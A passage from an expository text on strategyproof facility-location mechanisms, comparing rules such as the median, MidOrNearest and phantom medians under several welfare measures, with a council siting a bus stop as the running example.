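LRM guarantees a better ratio for maximum distance than any deterministic truthful rule, but it is worse than MidOrNearest for egalitarian welfare. With agents at 0 and 1, LRM places the facility at one of the ends half the time, which leaves the agent at the other end with zero utility. The expected lowest utility is 0.25, while the best possible is 0.50, so the ratio is 2.

Combining the two rules gives a better ratio than using either alone. If the council tosses a fair coin and runs MidOrNearest on heads and LRM on tails, the ratio is 4/3. The combination is truthful in expectation because both rules are and nobody can influence the coin.

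Each rule's loss is the amount by which its expected lowest utility falls below the optimum, 1 − L/2. LRM's loss is L/4. MidOrNearest's loss is the distance from its facility to the midpoint between the outermost agents. That midpoint is at most (1 − L)/2 from the centre of the street, and MidOrNearest always places the facility at the midpoint, at the centre or between them, so its loss is at most (1 − L)/2. The lottery's loss is the average of the two, which is at most 1/4 − L/8, a quarter of the optimum. The lottery therefore achieves at least three quarters of the optimum.

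No truthful lottery can guarantee a ratio better than 4/3. In Procaccia and Tennenholtz's proof for lotteries, the agents end up at 0 and 2/3 (or the mirror image), and truthfulness makes the expected maximum distance at least 1/2 when 1/3 was possible. The expected lowest utility is then at most 1/2 when 2/3 was possible, which gives the 4/3 bound.

A council building one permanent stop may still prefer MidOrNearest. The coin toss improves the worst-case average, but one time in four it puts the stop at an outermost report. If people live at both ends of the street, someone then has to walk the whole kilometre. On the street with five households, the expected lowest utility is about 0.54 with the coin toss, while MidOrNearest guarantees 0.60.

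The result is different if the council judges people's prospects before the draw. Barak and Talgam-Cohen show that the coin flip between the leftmost and rightmost reports minimises the largest expected distance. It therefore also maximises the smallest expected utility. Its ratio is 1 whatever the value of B, because adding the same constant to everyone's utility leaves an optimal rule optimal.

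## When satisfaction is scaled to each person's position

In the egalitarian calculations, utility fell to 0 at the same distance for every agent. Satisfaction falls to 0 at the farthest an agent could have to walk, which depends on the agent's position. With the stop at 0, an agent at 1/2 has a utility of 1/2 but a satisfaction of 0, because no location on the street would be worse for that agent. An agent at 0 with the stop at 1/2 walks just as far but has a satisfaction of 1/2.

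Under this scaling the median is no longer always optimal for the sum, although its ratio is only 3/2. For the smallest satisfaction it has no guarantee at all. (As before, calculations without a named source are original.)

### Why divide by the worst distance?

Mei and colleagues apply the same division to facilities that people want nearby and to those, such as a waste plant, that they want far away. In both cases, each person's satisfaction then ranges from 0 to 1, wherever they live.

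Economists call adding up such scores relative utilitarianism. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derive it from weakened versions of a short list of reasonable conditions. The economist Kenneth Arrow had proved that no method of combining people's preferences meets all the original conditions. One of them is that a choice between two options may depend only on what people think of those two. Dhillon and Mertens drop this condition because one can tell how strongly somebody prefers x to y only by comparing both with other options.

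Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, illustrate the point with a choice for five children. In one outcome, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. In the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four of the five prefer the first outcome, but their rankings of the two don't show how little they have at stake. If each child's scale also includes an outcome in which that child dies, losing one toy barely registers on the four children's scales, while the cure spans almost all of the fifth child's scale.

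Aziz's *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* collects several practical arguments for this scaling, including that equal scales give everybody an equal say. Another is that the scores don't change if one person's costs are all multiplied by the same number, so a council using satisfaction doesn't need a common measure of how burdensome walking is. But this also means that a resident who finds every metre painful gets the same scores as a next-door neighbour who walks easily.

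The scores depend on which locations the council counts as possible. If two households are at 0 and 0.73 kilometres, with worst distances of 1 and 0.73 kilometres, the sum of their satisfactions is highest with the stop at 0.73. If the council then extends the street by an empty kilometre to the left, the worst distances become 1 and 1.73 kilometres, and the best location moves to 0, although neither household has moved. Under utilitarian welfare, changing the endpoints affected the ratios but not the ranking of locations.

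Peitler and Schlag accept this kind of dependence and defend it as useful context. They prove that two different sets of conditions both lead to adding up scaled utilities, with the scale running over the options currently available in one version and over every option possible in the setting in the other. A council would have to choose between these scales before excluding part of the street, and a council that wanted a particular result could pick the scale that produced it.

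The scaling is easier to defend for a thermostat than for a bus stop. Nobody can say whether two people are equally uncomfortable, so giving everyone the same satisfaction range is as reasonable as any other choice. Walking distances can already be compared in metres, but the scaling makes a metre count twice as much for a household in the middle as for one at the end.

Papers define "happiness" differently, so a designer should check the formula. Anastasiadis and Deligkas (2018), in *Heterogeneous Facility Location Games*, take the term from Mei and colleagues but divide an agent's utility by the highest utility that agent could get. For a single facility that everybody wants nearby, the highest utility is the same for all, so happiness by this definition is just ordinary utility. An agent at 1/2 with the facility at 0 then scores 1/2, rather than the 0 given by Mei and colleagues' formula.

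### The best location is a weighted median

With the facility at y, social satisfaction is

n − Σ wᵢ|xᵢ − y|, where wᵢ = 1 / max(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ).

Maximising total satisfaction therefore means minimising a weighted total distance, which a weighted median does. An agent's weight is 1 at either end and 2 in the middle.

The weights of the five households, from left to right, are 1.11, 1.18, 1.25, 1.67 and 1.25. The three on the left add up to 3.54 and the two on the right to 2.92, so 0.20 is still the best location. But if three households lived at 0 and two at 1/2, the three would have a combined weight of 3 and the two a combined weight of 4, so the best location would be 1/2.

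With three agents, the plain median always maximises social satisfaction. Any two agents together weigh at least 2 and the third weighs at most 2, so the third can't outweigh them.

A council can't simply build at the weighted median, because the weights depend on the reports and a household can gain by misreporting its position. In the example with households at 0 and 0.73, the weights are 1 and 1.37, so the stop goes at 0.73. If the household at 0 reports 0.30 instead, its weight rises to 1.43, which is now the larger weight. The stop moves to 0.30, and the household's walk falls from 0.73 to 0.30.

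The same lie works on the street with five households. The household at 0.80 can report 0.50, which raises its weight from 1.25 to 2. The two households on the right then have a combined weight of 3.67, against 3.54 for the other three, and the stop moves from 0.20 to 0.50. This rule can reward people for claiming to live nearer the centre than they do, whereas the midpoint and the mean reward them for claiming to live farther out.

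One of Aziz's arguments for equal scales is that they stop people from gaining influence by exaggerating how much they care. Here the council infers how much each person cares from their reported position instead of asking, so someone can gain influence by reporting a false position.

### The median's ratio is 3/2

The median mechanism ignores the weights, which keeps it truthful but can lead to a suboptimal location. Suppose half the agents are at 0 and half at 1/2, and the mechanism breaks ties to the left. It places the facility at 0, where the first half have a satisfaction of 1 and the second half have 0. At 1/2, the second half would have 1 and the first half 1/2. The total satisfaction at 1/2 is therefore 3/2 times the total at 0, and Mei and colleagues prove that the ratio of the optimal total to the median's is never larger.

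A proof can pair the agents from the outside in, as for total distance. Wang and colleagues use such pairs to get a ratio of 2 for agents who each have several positions, and with one position each the pairs give 3/2. Take a pair at a and b, with a on the left. The median lies between them. As the facility moves from a to b, the pair's combined satisfaction changes at a constant rate, so its highest value is at the agent with the larger weight and its lowest value in between is at the other. Let b have the larger weight. (If a does, swap left and right.)

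Suppose first that b is at or to the left of 1/2, and let t be b's weight divided by a's, which is between 1 and 2. The pair's combined satisfaction is

3 − t with the facility at a, and 1 + 1/t with the facility at b.

The ratio of the second to the first rises from 1 at t = 1 to 3/2 at t = 2, where a = 0 and b = 1/2. If b is to the right of 1/2, the two values are 1 + a/b and 1 + (1 − b)/(1 − a), and their ratio stays below 3/2. No pair's total satisfaction can therefore exceed 3/2 times its total under the median, and the same bound holds for all the pairs combined. If the number of agents is odd, the middle agent has no partner but already has a satisfaction of 1.

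This example gives a much lower ratio for small odd groups. With three agents at 0 and two at 1/2, the ratio is 3.5/3, or about 1.17. With 51 at 0 and 50 at 1/2, it is about 1.48.

In the worst case, the scaling causes the entire loss. With half the agents at 0 and half at 1/2, any stop between them gives the same total walking distance. The 3/2 ratio is a reason for concern only if the council is convinced that people in the middle deserve double weight.

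### Keeping the median away from the ends

Mei and colleagues improve the guarantee to 5/4 with a small change. The facility goes at the median report if that lies between 1/5 and 4/5. If the median is below 1/5, the facility goes at 1/5, and if it is above 4/5, at 4/5.

The rule is a phantom median with n + 1 phantoms, so it is group strategyproof, like the rule that kept the stop away from a blind bend. For five households, three phantoms are at 0.20 and three are at 0.80.

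To see where 1/5 comes from, let the facility stay between c and 1 − c. Two profiles pull c in opposite directions.

If every agent is at 0, the facility goes at c and each agent's satisfaction is 1 − c, when it could have been 1. The ratio is 1/(1 − c), which grows with c.

If half the agents are at 0 and half at 1/2, the facility again goes at c. An agent at 0 has a satisfaction of 1 − c and an agent at 1/2 has 2c, so together they have 1 + c, while the maximum possible is 3/2. The ratio of the maximum to the actual total is 3/(2 + 2c), which shrinks as c grows.

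| c | Everybody at 0 | Half at 0, half at 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain median) | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.10 | 1.11 | 1.36 |
| 0.20 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.30 | 1.43 | 1.15 |

The two ratios are equal when 2 + 2c = 3 − 3c, which gives c = 1/5 and a ratio of 5/4. No other profile is worse, which can again be checked pair by pair. If both members of a pair are to the left of 1/5, the ratio is at most 5/4, its value when both are at 0. If the facility lies between them, the worst pair is again the one at 0 and 1/2.

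The rule isn't efficient. If everybody on a one-kilometre street lives at the left end, the council builds the stop 200 metres away from them, which is a long way given that they all agree on where it should go. Aziz's note shows that this inefficiency is limited. If a rule always achieves at least four fifths of the best possible total satisfaction, no other location can multiply everybody's satisfaction by more than 5/4.

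The council can avoid this by removing one phantom from each group. Five households then have two phantoms at 0.20 and two at 0.80, which makes the rule efficient. The result changes only when all the reports are below 0.20 or all are above 0.80, and the stop then goes at the report nearest the middle. Everybody is closer to that point than to the old location, so total satisfaction never falls. The guarantee for groups of any size is still 5/4, because a large crowd at 0 and one agent at 1/5 bring the ratio arbitrarily close to it. Still, there seems to be no reason to prefer the original version.

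### How much better could a truthful rule do?

For two agents, Mei and colleagues show that the MidOrNearest rule has an approximation ratio of 8 − 4√3, or about 1.072, and that no truthful rule does better.

The worst case has one agent at 0 and another at b = √3 − 1, about 0.732. MidOrNearest places the facility at 1/2, where the agents' satisfactions are 0.500 and 0.683, for a total of 1.183. Placing it at b would give them 0.268 and 1, for a total of 1.268, which is about 1.07 times as much. For any b above 1/2, this ratio is 2b(2 − b)/(1 + b), which is largest at b = √3 − 1.

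No truthful rule can do better. Suppose two agents are at 0.268 and 0.732. These positions are symmetric about 1/2, so we can assume the rule builds at or to the left of 1/2. If the left agent were at 0 instead, it could still report 0.268 and get that same location, so a truthful rule must build at least as close to 0. The facility is therefore still at or to the left of 1/2, where total satisfaction is at most 1.183, compared with 1.268 at the best location, 0.732.

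The argument extends to any even number of agents by putting half of them at each position and moving them one at a time. Mei and colleagues state the bound for every n ≥ 2, but it can't hold for three agents, because the plain median is always optimal in that case. The bound does hold for rules that must work for groups of any size.

Wang and colleagues cite a lower bound of 1.086 from the 2019 journal article by Mei and colleagues, while Walsh cites 8 − 4√3 (about 1.072) from the same article. The higher figure can't be a lower bound for two agents, because MidOrNearest achieves a ratio of 1.072 for them, but it matches a bound for large groups.

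Suppose about 41% of a large group live at 1/2 and the rest live at 0. The people at 1/2 have the larger combined weight, so the best location is 1/2. If the 41% live at 1 instead, everyone has a weight of 1 and the best location is 0. A truthful rule can't choose the best location in both cases, because each person at 1 could report 1/2 instead. When people move from 1/2 to 1, the facility must therefore stay where it is or move right.

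Let y be the location in the first case. The average satisfaction there is 0.586 + 0.243y, and the best possible is 0.707. In the second case the average is at most 0.586 − 0.172y, and the best possible is 0.586. Since a larger y raises the first average but lowers the limit on the second, the best compromise is y = 0.27, which gives a ratio of about 1.0858 in both cases. With the share at exactly √2 − 1, the ratio is 5/2 − √2. This rounds to 1.086, so it is very probably the bound that Wang and colleagues cite.

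Choosing the location by lottery can't get below either bound. The same arguments apply to the lottery's average location, and building there gives at least as much total satisfaction as the lottery does on average.

For rules that must handle any number of agents, the best possible ratio is therefore between 1.086 and 1.25. MidOrNearest does not narrow this range. In its worst case for total welfare, every agent is at one end or the other, where satisfaction equals utility, so its ratio again approaches 2 in large groups.

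### The smallest satisfaction

The median does much worse if the council wants to help the least satisfied person. With two agents at 0 and one at 1/2, the median places the facility at 0, which leaves the agent at 1/2 with a satisfaction of 0. Placing it at 1/3 would give everyone a satisfaction of at least 2/3. The approximation ratio is therefore unbounded, even though nobody walks more than half the street. For egalitarian welfare, the same profile gives a ratio of only 3/2.

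An agent's satisfaction is 0 only if the facility is at the end of the street farther from that agent. The confined median places the facility at an end only if every agent asks for it there, and the original version never does. Both versions therefore have finite ratios. In the worst case for each, most agents are at 0.20 and one is at 1. The lone agent has a satisfaction of 0.20, although everybody could have had 5/9, so the ratio is about 2.78 for groups of any size.

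Always building at 1/2 does better in the worst case. Each person's distance from the middle of the street is at most half the greatest possible distance between them and a facility. Wang and colleagues prove that this rule has an approximation ratio of 2, the same as for egalitarian welfare.

Both Walsh and Wang et al. credit the 2019 article with a lower bound of 4/3 for deterministic truthful rules. MidOrNearest reaches this bound, though neither names a rule that does.

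To see this, let a be the leftmost agent's position and b the rightmost agent's. Only these two matter, because among the agents on one side of the facility, the farthest is always the least satisfied. If they are on opposite sides of 1/2, the highest possible minimum satisfaction is

1 / (1 − a + b),

or 1 divided by 1 plus the distance between them. For the five households this is 1/1.7, about 0.59. MidOrNearest builds at 1/2, where the smaller of the two satisfactions is 1/(2M), with M the larger of 1 − a and b. The ratio is therefore 2M/(1 − a + b). Both 1 − a and b are between 1/2 and 1, so the ratio is largest when one is 1 and the other is 1/2, and it is then 4/3. This happens with agents at 1/2 and 1: the one at 1 gets 1/2, when both could have had 2/3.

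If everybody is in the left half, MidOrNearest places the facility at b, and the ratio is 2(1 − a)/(2 − a − b), which is again at most 4/3. By symmetry, the same bound holds if everybody is in the right half. The result also extends to people who each have several positions and care only about the farthest, since Wang and colleagues show that such a person's satisfaction depends only on the midpoint of those positions.

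The lower bound uses the same lie as the lower bound for maximum distance. Suppose a truthful rule builds at some point b ≥ 1/2 when the agents are at 0 and 1. It must also build at b when the agents are at 0 and b, because otherwise the agent at b would gain by reporting 1. The agent at 0 then has a satisfaction of 1 − b, although another location would give both agents 1/(1 + b). The ratio is 1/(1 − b²), which is at least 4/3.

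MidOrNearest is also the only deterministic, anonymous, efficient and truthful rule that achieves 4/3. The profile used to prove its uniqueness for egalitarian welfare gives a ratio of 1/(p(2 − p)) here, where p is the leftmost phantom, and this exceeds 4/3 whenever p < 1/2.

Here is how the rules compare, with worst-case ratios for groups of any size and the scores of the five households.

| Rule | Ratio for social satisfaction | Ratio for minimum satisfaction | Stop | Social satisfaction | Minimum satisfaction |
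|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.5 | unbounded | 0.20 | 3.41 | 0.25 |
| Median confined to 0.20–0.80 | 1.25 | 2.78 | 0.20 | 3.41 | 0.25 |
| MidOrNearest | 2 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 3.23 | 0.56 |
| Always 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 3.23 | 0.56 |

On this street, choosing MidOrNearest over the median lowers total satisfaction by about 5% and more than doubles the smallest satisfaction. The loss can approach half the total when nearly everybody lives at one end.

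## Aims between the total and the worst-off

The measures so far either add up everybody's score or look only at the worst one. A council that cares about both can use a single measure that lies in between. The median has a decent guarantee if the measure only gives long walks more weight. It does worse if the measure looks at how evenly people benefit. (Calculations without a named source are again original.)

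### Giving long walks more weight

The *p-norm* of the agents' distances d₁ to dₙ is

(d₁^p + d₂^p + … + dₙ^p)^(1/p),

where p is an exponent of 1 or more, not a phantom as in earlier sections. At p = 1 this is the total distance. The larger p is, the more the longest walks dominate, and at p = ∞ only the maximum distance counts. The usual choice in between is p = 2, which ranks locations by the sum of squared distances, so a walk twice as long counts four times as much.

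Here is how the median does for the five households as p grows.

| p | Best location | Norm there | Norm at the median | Ratio on this street | Worst ratio on any profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.150 | 1.150 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.623 | 0.730 | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.497 | 0.655 | 1.32 | 1.59 |
| ∞ | 0.45 | 0.350 | 0.600 | 1.71 | 2 |

Feigenbaum, Sethuraman and Ye (2013) proved in *Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location* that the median's ratio is 2^(1−1/p) for every p. The last column follows from this formula.

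Chan, Lin and Wang (2026) give a short proof in *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Euclidean Facility Location Problems under $L_p$-norm Social Cost*. They pair each agent on the left of the median with one on the right. If a pair is g apart, their distances to the median add up to g, so the p-th powers of those distances add up to at most g^p. From any other location the two distances add up to at least g, so their p-th powers add up to at least 2(g/2)^p = g^p/2^(p−1), the value when each distance is g/2. Each pair's sum under the median is therefore at most 2^(p−1) times the smallest possible, and so is the sum over all pairs. Taking the p-th root gives the bound 2^(1−1/p).

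The median reaches the ratio 2^(p−1) when half of the n agents are at 0 and half are at 1. It places the facility at 0, so half the agents travel a distance of 1 and the p-th powers of the distances add up to n/2. If the facility were at 1/2, every agent would travel 1/2 and the sum would be n/2^p, which is smaller by that factor.

Feigenbaum and colleagues prove that no deterministic truthful rule has a better ratio, using the same lie that set the limit for maximum distance. With only two agents, placing the facility at either one gives a ratio of 2^(1−1/p), so a better rule would always have to place it strictly between them. The limit applies to rules that must work for groups of any size. With exactly three agents, the median's ratio at p = 2 is about 1.22, below the general limit of about 1.41.

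Chan and colleagues also prove that the median is within a factor of 2 of the optimum under every norm that treats all agents alike and never decreases when an agent's distance grows. One such norm is the sum of the two largest distances. For the households, this sum is 1.00 at the median and 0.70 at the best location.

### Squared distance

The mean minimises the sum of squared distances, and building at y instead adds n(y − mean)² to that sum. For the five households, the sum is 0.388 at the mean (0.37). The median is 0.17 from the mean, so the sum there is 0.388 + 5 × 0.17² = 0.5325.

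Feldman and Wilf (2011), in *Strategyproof Location on a Network and the mini-Sum-of-Squares Objective*, show that the median's ratio for the sum of squared distances is 2, the best possible for a deterministic truthful rule. The table lists 1.41 at p = 2 because the norm is the square root of this sum. Other rules can do far worse. With 99 agents at 0 and one at 1/2, MidOrNearest builds at 1/2, and the squared distances add up to 24.75, 100 times the minimum.

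As with total distance, the ratio exaggerates losses on profiles where the minimum is small. If we instead measure the amount added to the minimum sum of squares, n(y − mean)², evenly spaced phantoms have a better worst case than the median or MidOrNearest. Both of those rules can put the stop almost 1/2 away from the mean, but evenly spaced phantoms never put it more than 1/4 away. If they put the stop at y, at least a share y of the agents are at or to the right of it and at least a share 1 − y are at or to the left. The mean is then at most y(1 − y) from the stop, and y(1 − y) is at most 1/4. The most this rule can add to the sum of squares is therefore about a quarter of what the median can add. On the street, it puts the stop at 0.40, where the sum is 0.3925, almost the minimum.

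A lottery can improve on the median's ratio. Feldman and Wilf use the fair coin toss from earlier, choosing the mean on heads and a randomly drawn report on tails. The mean gives the minimum sum, and a randomly drawn report gives exactly twice the minimum on average, so the lottery's expected sum is 1.5 times the minimum on every profile. For the households, the expected sum is 0.582, which is worse than the median's 0.5325.

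No truthful lottery has a ratio below 1.5 for the sum of squared distances. Feldman and Wilf move agents through a series of profiles, using truthfulness to limit how the facility's expected distances can change at each step. They end with half the agents at one point and half at another. Call these points 0 and 1. The facility's expected distances from 1/4 and 3/4 must then add up to at least 3/4, or come arbitrarily close to it. If the facility is a distance t from 1/2, the sum of its distances from 1/4 and 3/4 is at most 2t² + 1/2, so the expected value of t² is at least 1/8. The sum of squared distances to the agents is n(1/4 + t²), so its expected value is at least 3n/8, which is 1.5 times the minimum of n/4.

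This lottery is not truthful if households' dislike of a walk is proportional to the square of its length. It therefore makes sense only if the council squares distances to reflect its own concern about long walks, while the households care about expected distance.

For whole-number exponents above 2, Feigenbaum and colleagues found that a large class of lotteries can't beat the median in large groups. These lotteries choose, with fixed probabilities, between particular agents' reports, reports at particular places in the sorted list, and the location that minimises the p-norm. One agent can move this last location too easily. Suppose p = 3, with 50 agents at one point and 50 at another. The best location is halfway between them. By exaggerating their position by about seven times the gap, one agent can pull it to their own location, whereas the same lie moves the mean by only 7% of the gap.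 A truthful lottery can therefore give the best location only a small probability, which shrinks to zero as the group grows.

That result left open whether some other lottery could help, and Chan and colleagues show that Feldman and Wilf's does. Because it uses the mean instead of the best location, it stays truthful for any p the council chooses. Its ratio for p ≥ 2 is at most

(2^(1−2/p) + 2^(1−1/p)) / 2,

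which is below the median's for every finite p. At p = 3 it is 1.42, compared with 1.59. The advantage disappears as p grows, since both ratios approach 2.

### Nash welfare

*Nash welfare* multiplies the agents' utilities instead of adding them. It is zero if any agent's utility is zero, and otherwise it rises with every agent's utility. For the households, it is highest with the stop at about 0.29, between the median and the midpoint. The location that maximizes it isn't always between those two points. In an example from Lam and colleagues, with three agents at 0, three at 1/2 and one at 1, the median and the midpoint are both 1/2, but Nash welfare is highest at about 0.446.

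The best location for two agents is the midpoint, but if a council builds there, agents can gain by lying about their positions. The median is truthful, but its approximation ratio is unbounded because, with agents at 0 and 1, it leaves one of them with a utility of zero.

Lam and colleagues give MidOrNearest an approximation ratio of 2^(n−2) for three or more agents, while Walsh gives 2. The ratios differ because Lam and colleagues compare the products of the agents' utilities directly, while Walsh first takes the n-th root of each product. Both ratios come from the same profile, with n − 1 agents at 0 and one at 1/2. MidOrNearest places the facility at 1/2, so the product is (1/2)^(n−1), while a facility at 0 would make it 1/2. The ratio of these products is 2^(n−2), and taking n-th roots turns it into 2^((n−2)/n), which approaches 2 as n grows.

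| Agents | Ratio of the products | Ratio of the n-th roots |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 262,144 | 1.87 |
| 100 | about 3 × 10²⁹ | 1.97 |

The root of the product is the geometric mean of the agents' utilities. Taking the root never changes which of two locations is better for a given group, but it stops small differences from compounding. If one location gives each of 100 agents 1% more utility than another, its product is 2.7 times as large, but its root is only 1.01 times as large. Because the root is on the same scale as one person's utility, a council can compare ratios between groups of different sizes.

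This also explains why Lam and colleagues could prove that no deterministic truthful rule keeps the ratio of the products below a constant. They put k agents at 0 and k at 1/4. If the rule builds at 1/4, the best product is (49/48)^k times as large as the rule's, and the ratio is larger still if it builds farther right. If it builds to the left of 1/4, truthfulness keeps the facility there when the second group moves to 1, and the ratio is then at least (4/3)^k. Both ratios grow without limit as k increases. But the 2k-th root of the first is only about 1.01 whatever the value of k, which is too small a loss to be much of a reason to reject a rule.

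I would therefore use the root when judging rules. MidOrNearest then has a reasonable guarantee, and LRM has a worse one, since Walsh shows that its ratio reaches 4 in large groups. Taking the root doesn't help the median, because the root of zero is still zero. This result, like the one for egalitarian welfare, depends on assuming that a stop one kilometre away is worthless.

### Equality

The *Gini index* measures how unequal the utilities u₁ to uₙ are. Its formula is

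Σᵢ Σⱼ |uᵢ − uⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ uᵢ),

which is half the average difference between two agents' utilities, divided by the average utility.

Walsh applies the Gini index to utilities because applying it to distances can favour absurd locations. Suppose eight households live at 1/2, one at 0 and one at 1. With the stop at 1/2, eight households walk nothing, and the Gini index of the distances is 0.80. With the stop at 0, eight households walk half the street and one walks all of it, yet the index falls to 0.18.

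Even for utilities, no truthful rule keeps the ratio finite, because a rule with a finite ratio would have to achieve perfect equality whenever that is possible. For two agents, this means always building at the midpoint, which rewards lying. A lottery doesn't help, because it would have to choose the midpoint with certainty.

On Walsh's alternative measure, 1 minus the index, the leftmost rule has an approximation ratio of n and the median has a ratio of 2. The median does worst with two agents, one at 0 and one at 1, because one gets everything and the other gets nothing.

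Walsh gives a worst ratio of 6/5 for MidOrNearest, but this is slightly too low for groups of five and for groups of seven or more. Suppose three agents are at 0 and two are at 1/2. The rule builds at 1/2, which gives three agents a utility of 1/2 and two a utility of 1, so the Gini index is 6/35. A facility at 1/4 would give everyone 3/4 and reduce the index to 0. The ratio is therefore 1/(1 − 6/35) = 35/29, or about 1.207. Walsh's proof assumes that inequality is greatest when only one agent has a utility of 1, but in larger groups it is greatest when about 41% of agents do. For groups of any size, the ratio is at most (1 + √2)/2, which is also about 1.207.

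The correction hardly changes the case for MidOrNearest. Walsh's phantom test shows that no deterministic rule that is anonymous, efficient and truthful can guarantee a ratio below 6/5, so MidOrNearest's ratio is within 1% of the best possible for such a rule. Its ratio is exactly 6/5 for groups of two, three, four or six.

Equality alone is a poor aim. If everybody lives at 0.10, a stop at 0.80 gives them all the same long walk, which is perfectly equal. A council should therefore use the index only to choose among efficient rules.

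On the five households' street, three such rules score as follows. Nash welfare here is the fifth root of the product.

| Rule | Stop | Sum of squares | Nash welfare | 1 − Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.20 | 0.533 | 0.729 | 0.839 |
| Evenly spaced phantoms | 0.40 | 0.393 | 0.726 | 0.945 |
| MidOrNearest | 0.50 | 0.473 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Best possible score | varies | 0.388 | 0.735 | 0.945 |

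The median scores higher than MidOrNearest on Nash welfare here, even though the median's approximation ratio is unbounded. The evenly spaced phantoms come within about 1% of the best score on all three measures, but the ranking could differ on another street.

### Fair shares for groups

A council may also want each group's benefit to reflect its size. Aziz and colleagues consider several versions of this idea. *Individual fair share* requires that each of the n agents gets a utility of at least 1/n. *Unanimous fair share* requires that if k agents are at the same point, each gets at least k/n. The strongest version, which they call *proportional fairness*, also covers groups that live close together. If k agents live within a stretch of length r, each must get at least k/n − r.

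The three households on the left of the street live within 0.10 of each other, so proportional fairness requires that each get a utility of at least 3/5 − 0.10 = 0.50. The median meets every such requirement on this street. It fails when two agents are at 0 and one is at 1, because it places the facility at 0 and the agent at 1 gets a utility of 0 instead of 1/3. The agents at 0 need the facility within 1/3 of them, and the agent at 1 needs it within 2/3, so the only location that satisfies both is 1/3.

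With three agents, the evenly spaced phantoms are at 1/3 and 2/3. The combined list is 0, 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1, and its median is 1/3, as required.

This works for any group. Suppose k agents share a point and the facility is more than (n − k)/n to the right of them. It is then also to the right of the n − k phantoms at 1/n, 2/n, …, (n − k)/n. With the k agents, that makes n entries to the left of the facility. But the facility is the n-th smallest entry, so at most n − 1 entries can be to its left. The group is therefore never more than (n − k)/n away, and each member gets at least k/n. If the group is spread over an interval of length r, its farthest member is at most (n − k)/n + r away.

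Aziz and colleagues prove that no other truthful rule guarantees unanimous fair share. When k agents are at 1 and the rest are at 0, only a facility at k/n gives both groups their shares, and this fixes the position of every phantom. MidOrNearest gives everybody at least 1/2, which is enough for individual fair share. But if 99 agents are at 0 and one is at 1, the 99 get 1/2 each instead of the 0.99 that unanimous fair share requires.

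These shares depend on where the street ends. Aziz and colleagues consider a version that replaces the length of the street with the distance between the outermost agents. No truthful rule satisfies this version, because with two agents it would always require the midpoint.

The guarantee can reduce total welfare. When about 29% of a large group is at 1 and the rest are at 0, the phantoms put the facility at 0.29, but welfare is highest at 0, where it is about 1.207 times as large. Aziz and colleagues show that no rule with unanimous fair share can guarantee a lower ratio, even if it rewards lying.

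A council that wants to promise only the individual share can stay closer to the median. The Constrained Median places the facility at the median report if that lies between 1/n and 1 − 1/n. If the median is below 1/n, the facility goes at 1/n or at the rightmost report, whichever is further left. The rule is symmetric at the other end. Everybody gets at least 1/n, because a facility between 1/n and 1 − 1/n is at most 1 − 1/n from anybody, and the facility can be outside that range only if all the agents are at the same end, within 1/n of each other.

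For five households, the range runs from 0.20 to 0.80, so this rule is the same as the efficient version of the confined median for social satisfaction. It leaves the stop at 0.20. The two rules differ in larger groups because this rule's range widens as n grows.

The Constrained Median's ratio for total welfare is

1 + (n − 2)/(n² − 2n + 2),

which Aziz and colleagues prove is the lowest for any rule with individual fair share. It is 1.18 for five agents and 1.01 for 100. The cost is low in large groups because the promise is small. If 99 households live at one end of a one-kilometre street and one at the other, the rule moves the stop 10 metres from the median. The lone household still walks 990 metres, and the other 99 each walk 10 metres that they could have avoided.

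For groups of up to five, evenly spaced phantoms have the same worst-case ratio for total welfare as the Constrained Median, so these groups can get the stronger fairness guarantee without worsening that ratio.

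## When the facility can stand only on certain sites

A bus stop needs a kerb with room for a shelter, so a council may have only a few sites to choose from, and the median report will often fall between them. The council can then build at the allowed site nearest to the median. People who care only about distance still have no reason to lie, but the guarantees get worse. The median minimises total distance when the stop can go anywhere. With restricted sites, the adapted rule can make the total three times as large as necessary. (Calculations without a named source are again original.)

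### Moving the median to the nearest site

The council publishes the list of sites, collects the reports and builds at the site nearest to the median report. It decides in advance which site to use if the median is exactly halfway between two. Walsh allows sites to be stretches of the line as well as single points, which covers a school that has to be within 500 metres of a bus stop.

Suppose the stop goes at site s when an agent is truthful. If that agent is at the median, s is already its nearest site. If it is to the right of the median, a lie can only leave the median where it is or move it left, so the stop stays at s or moves to a site t further left. The median is at least as close to s as to t, and the agent is to the right of the median, so the agent is closer to s than to t and the lie doesn't help. The same argument works for any phantom median. Walsh reports that, by a theorem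 of Massó and Moreno de Barreda, moving phantom medians to the nearest site gives all the anonymous, efficient and truthful rules for restricted sites.

The adapted rule is still group strategyproof, but unlike the median, it lets a household misreport to help another without making itself worse off. Suppose the sites are at 0 and 1 km, ties go left, and three households live at 0, 0.50 and 1 km. If they all report truthfully, the stop goes at 0. The middle household walks 500 metres to either site, so it can report 0.60 km and move the stop to its neighbour at 1 km without walking any farther itself.

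As in the earlier example of the bridge, the rule can also reward a false report when people weigh left and right differently. With sites at 0, 0.50 and 1, the stop for the five households goes at 0, the site nearest the median of 0.20. If the street climbs towards 0 and the household at 0.20 would rather have the stop at 0.50, it can move the stop there by reporting 0.30.

The council would do better to ask each household for its favourite site instead of its position, and to build at the median of the answers. Kanellopoulos and Voudouris (2026), in *Truthful Two-Facility Location with Candidate Locations in Metric Spaces*, explain why rules of this kind are truthful. When everyone else's answers are fixed, an agent can only choose among the sites in some interval, and naming its favourite gets it the best of these as long as its preferences over the sites are single-peaked. The household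 on the hill would name 0.50, so the answers would be 0, 0, 0.50, 0.50 and 1, and the stop would go at 0.50 without anybody lying.

If people care only about distance, naming the nearest site gives the same result as reporting a position, apart from ties. In *On Voting and Facility Location*, Feldman, Fiat and Golomb (2015) compare rules that ask for a favourite site, a full ranking of the sites or an exact position. For total distance, the best ratio a deterministic truthful rule can guarantee is 3 in all three cases, so the council can use the shorter form, which asks only for the nearest site, without weakening that guarantee.

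### How much the guarantees suffer

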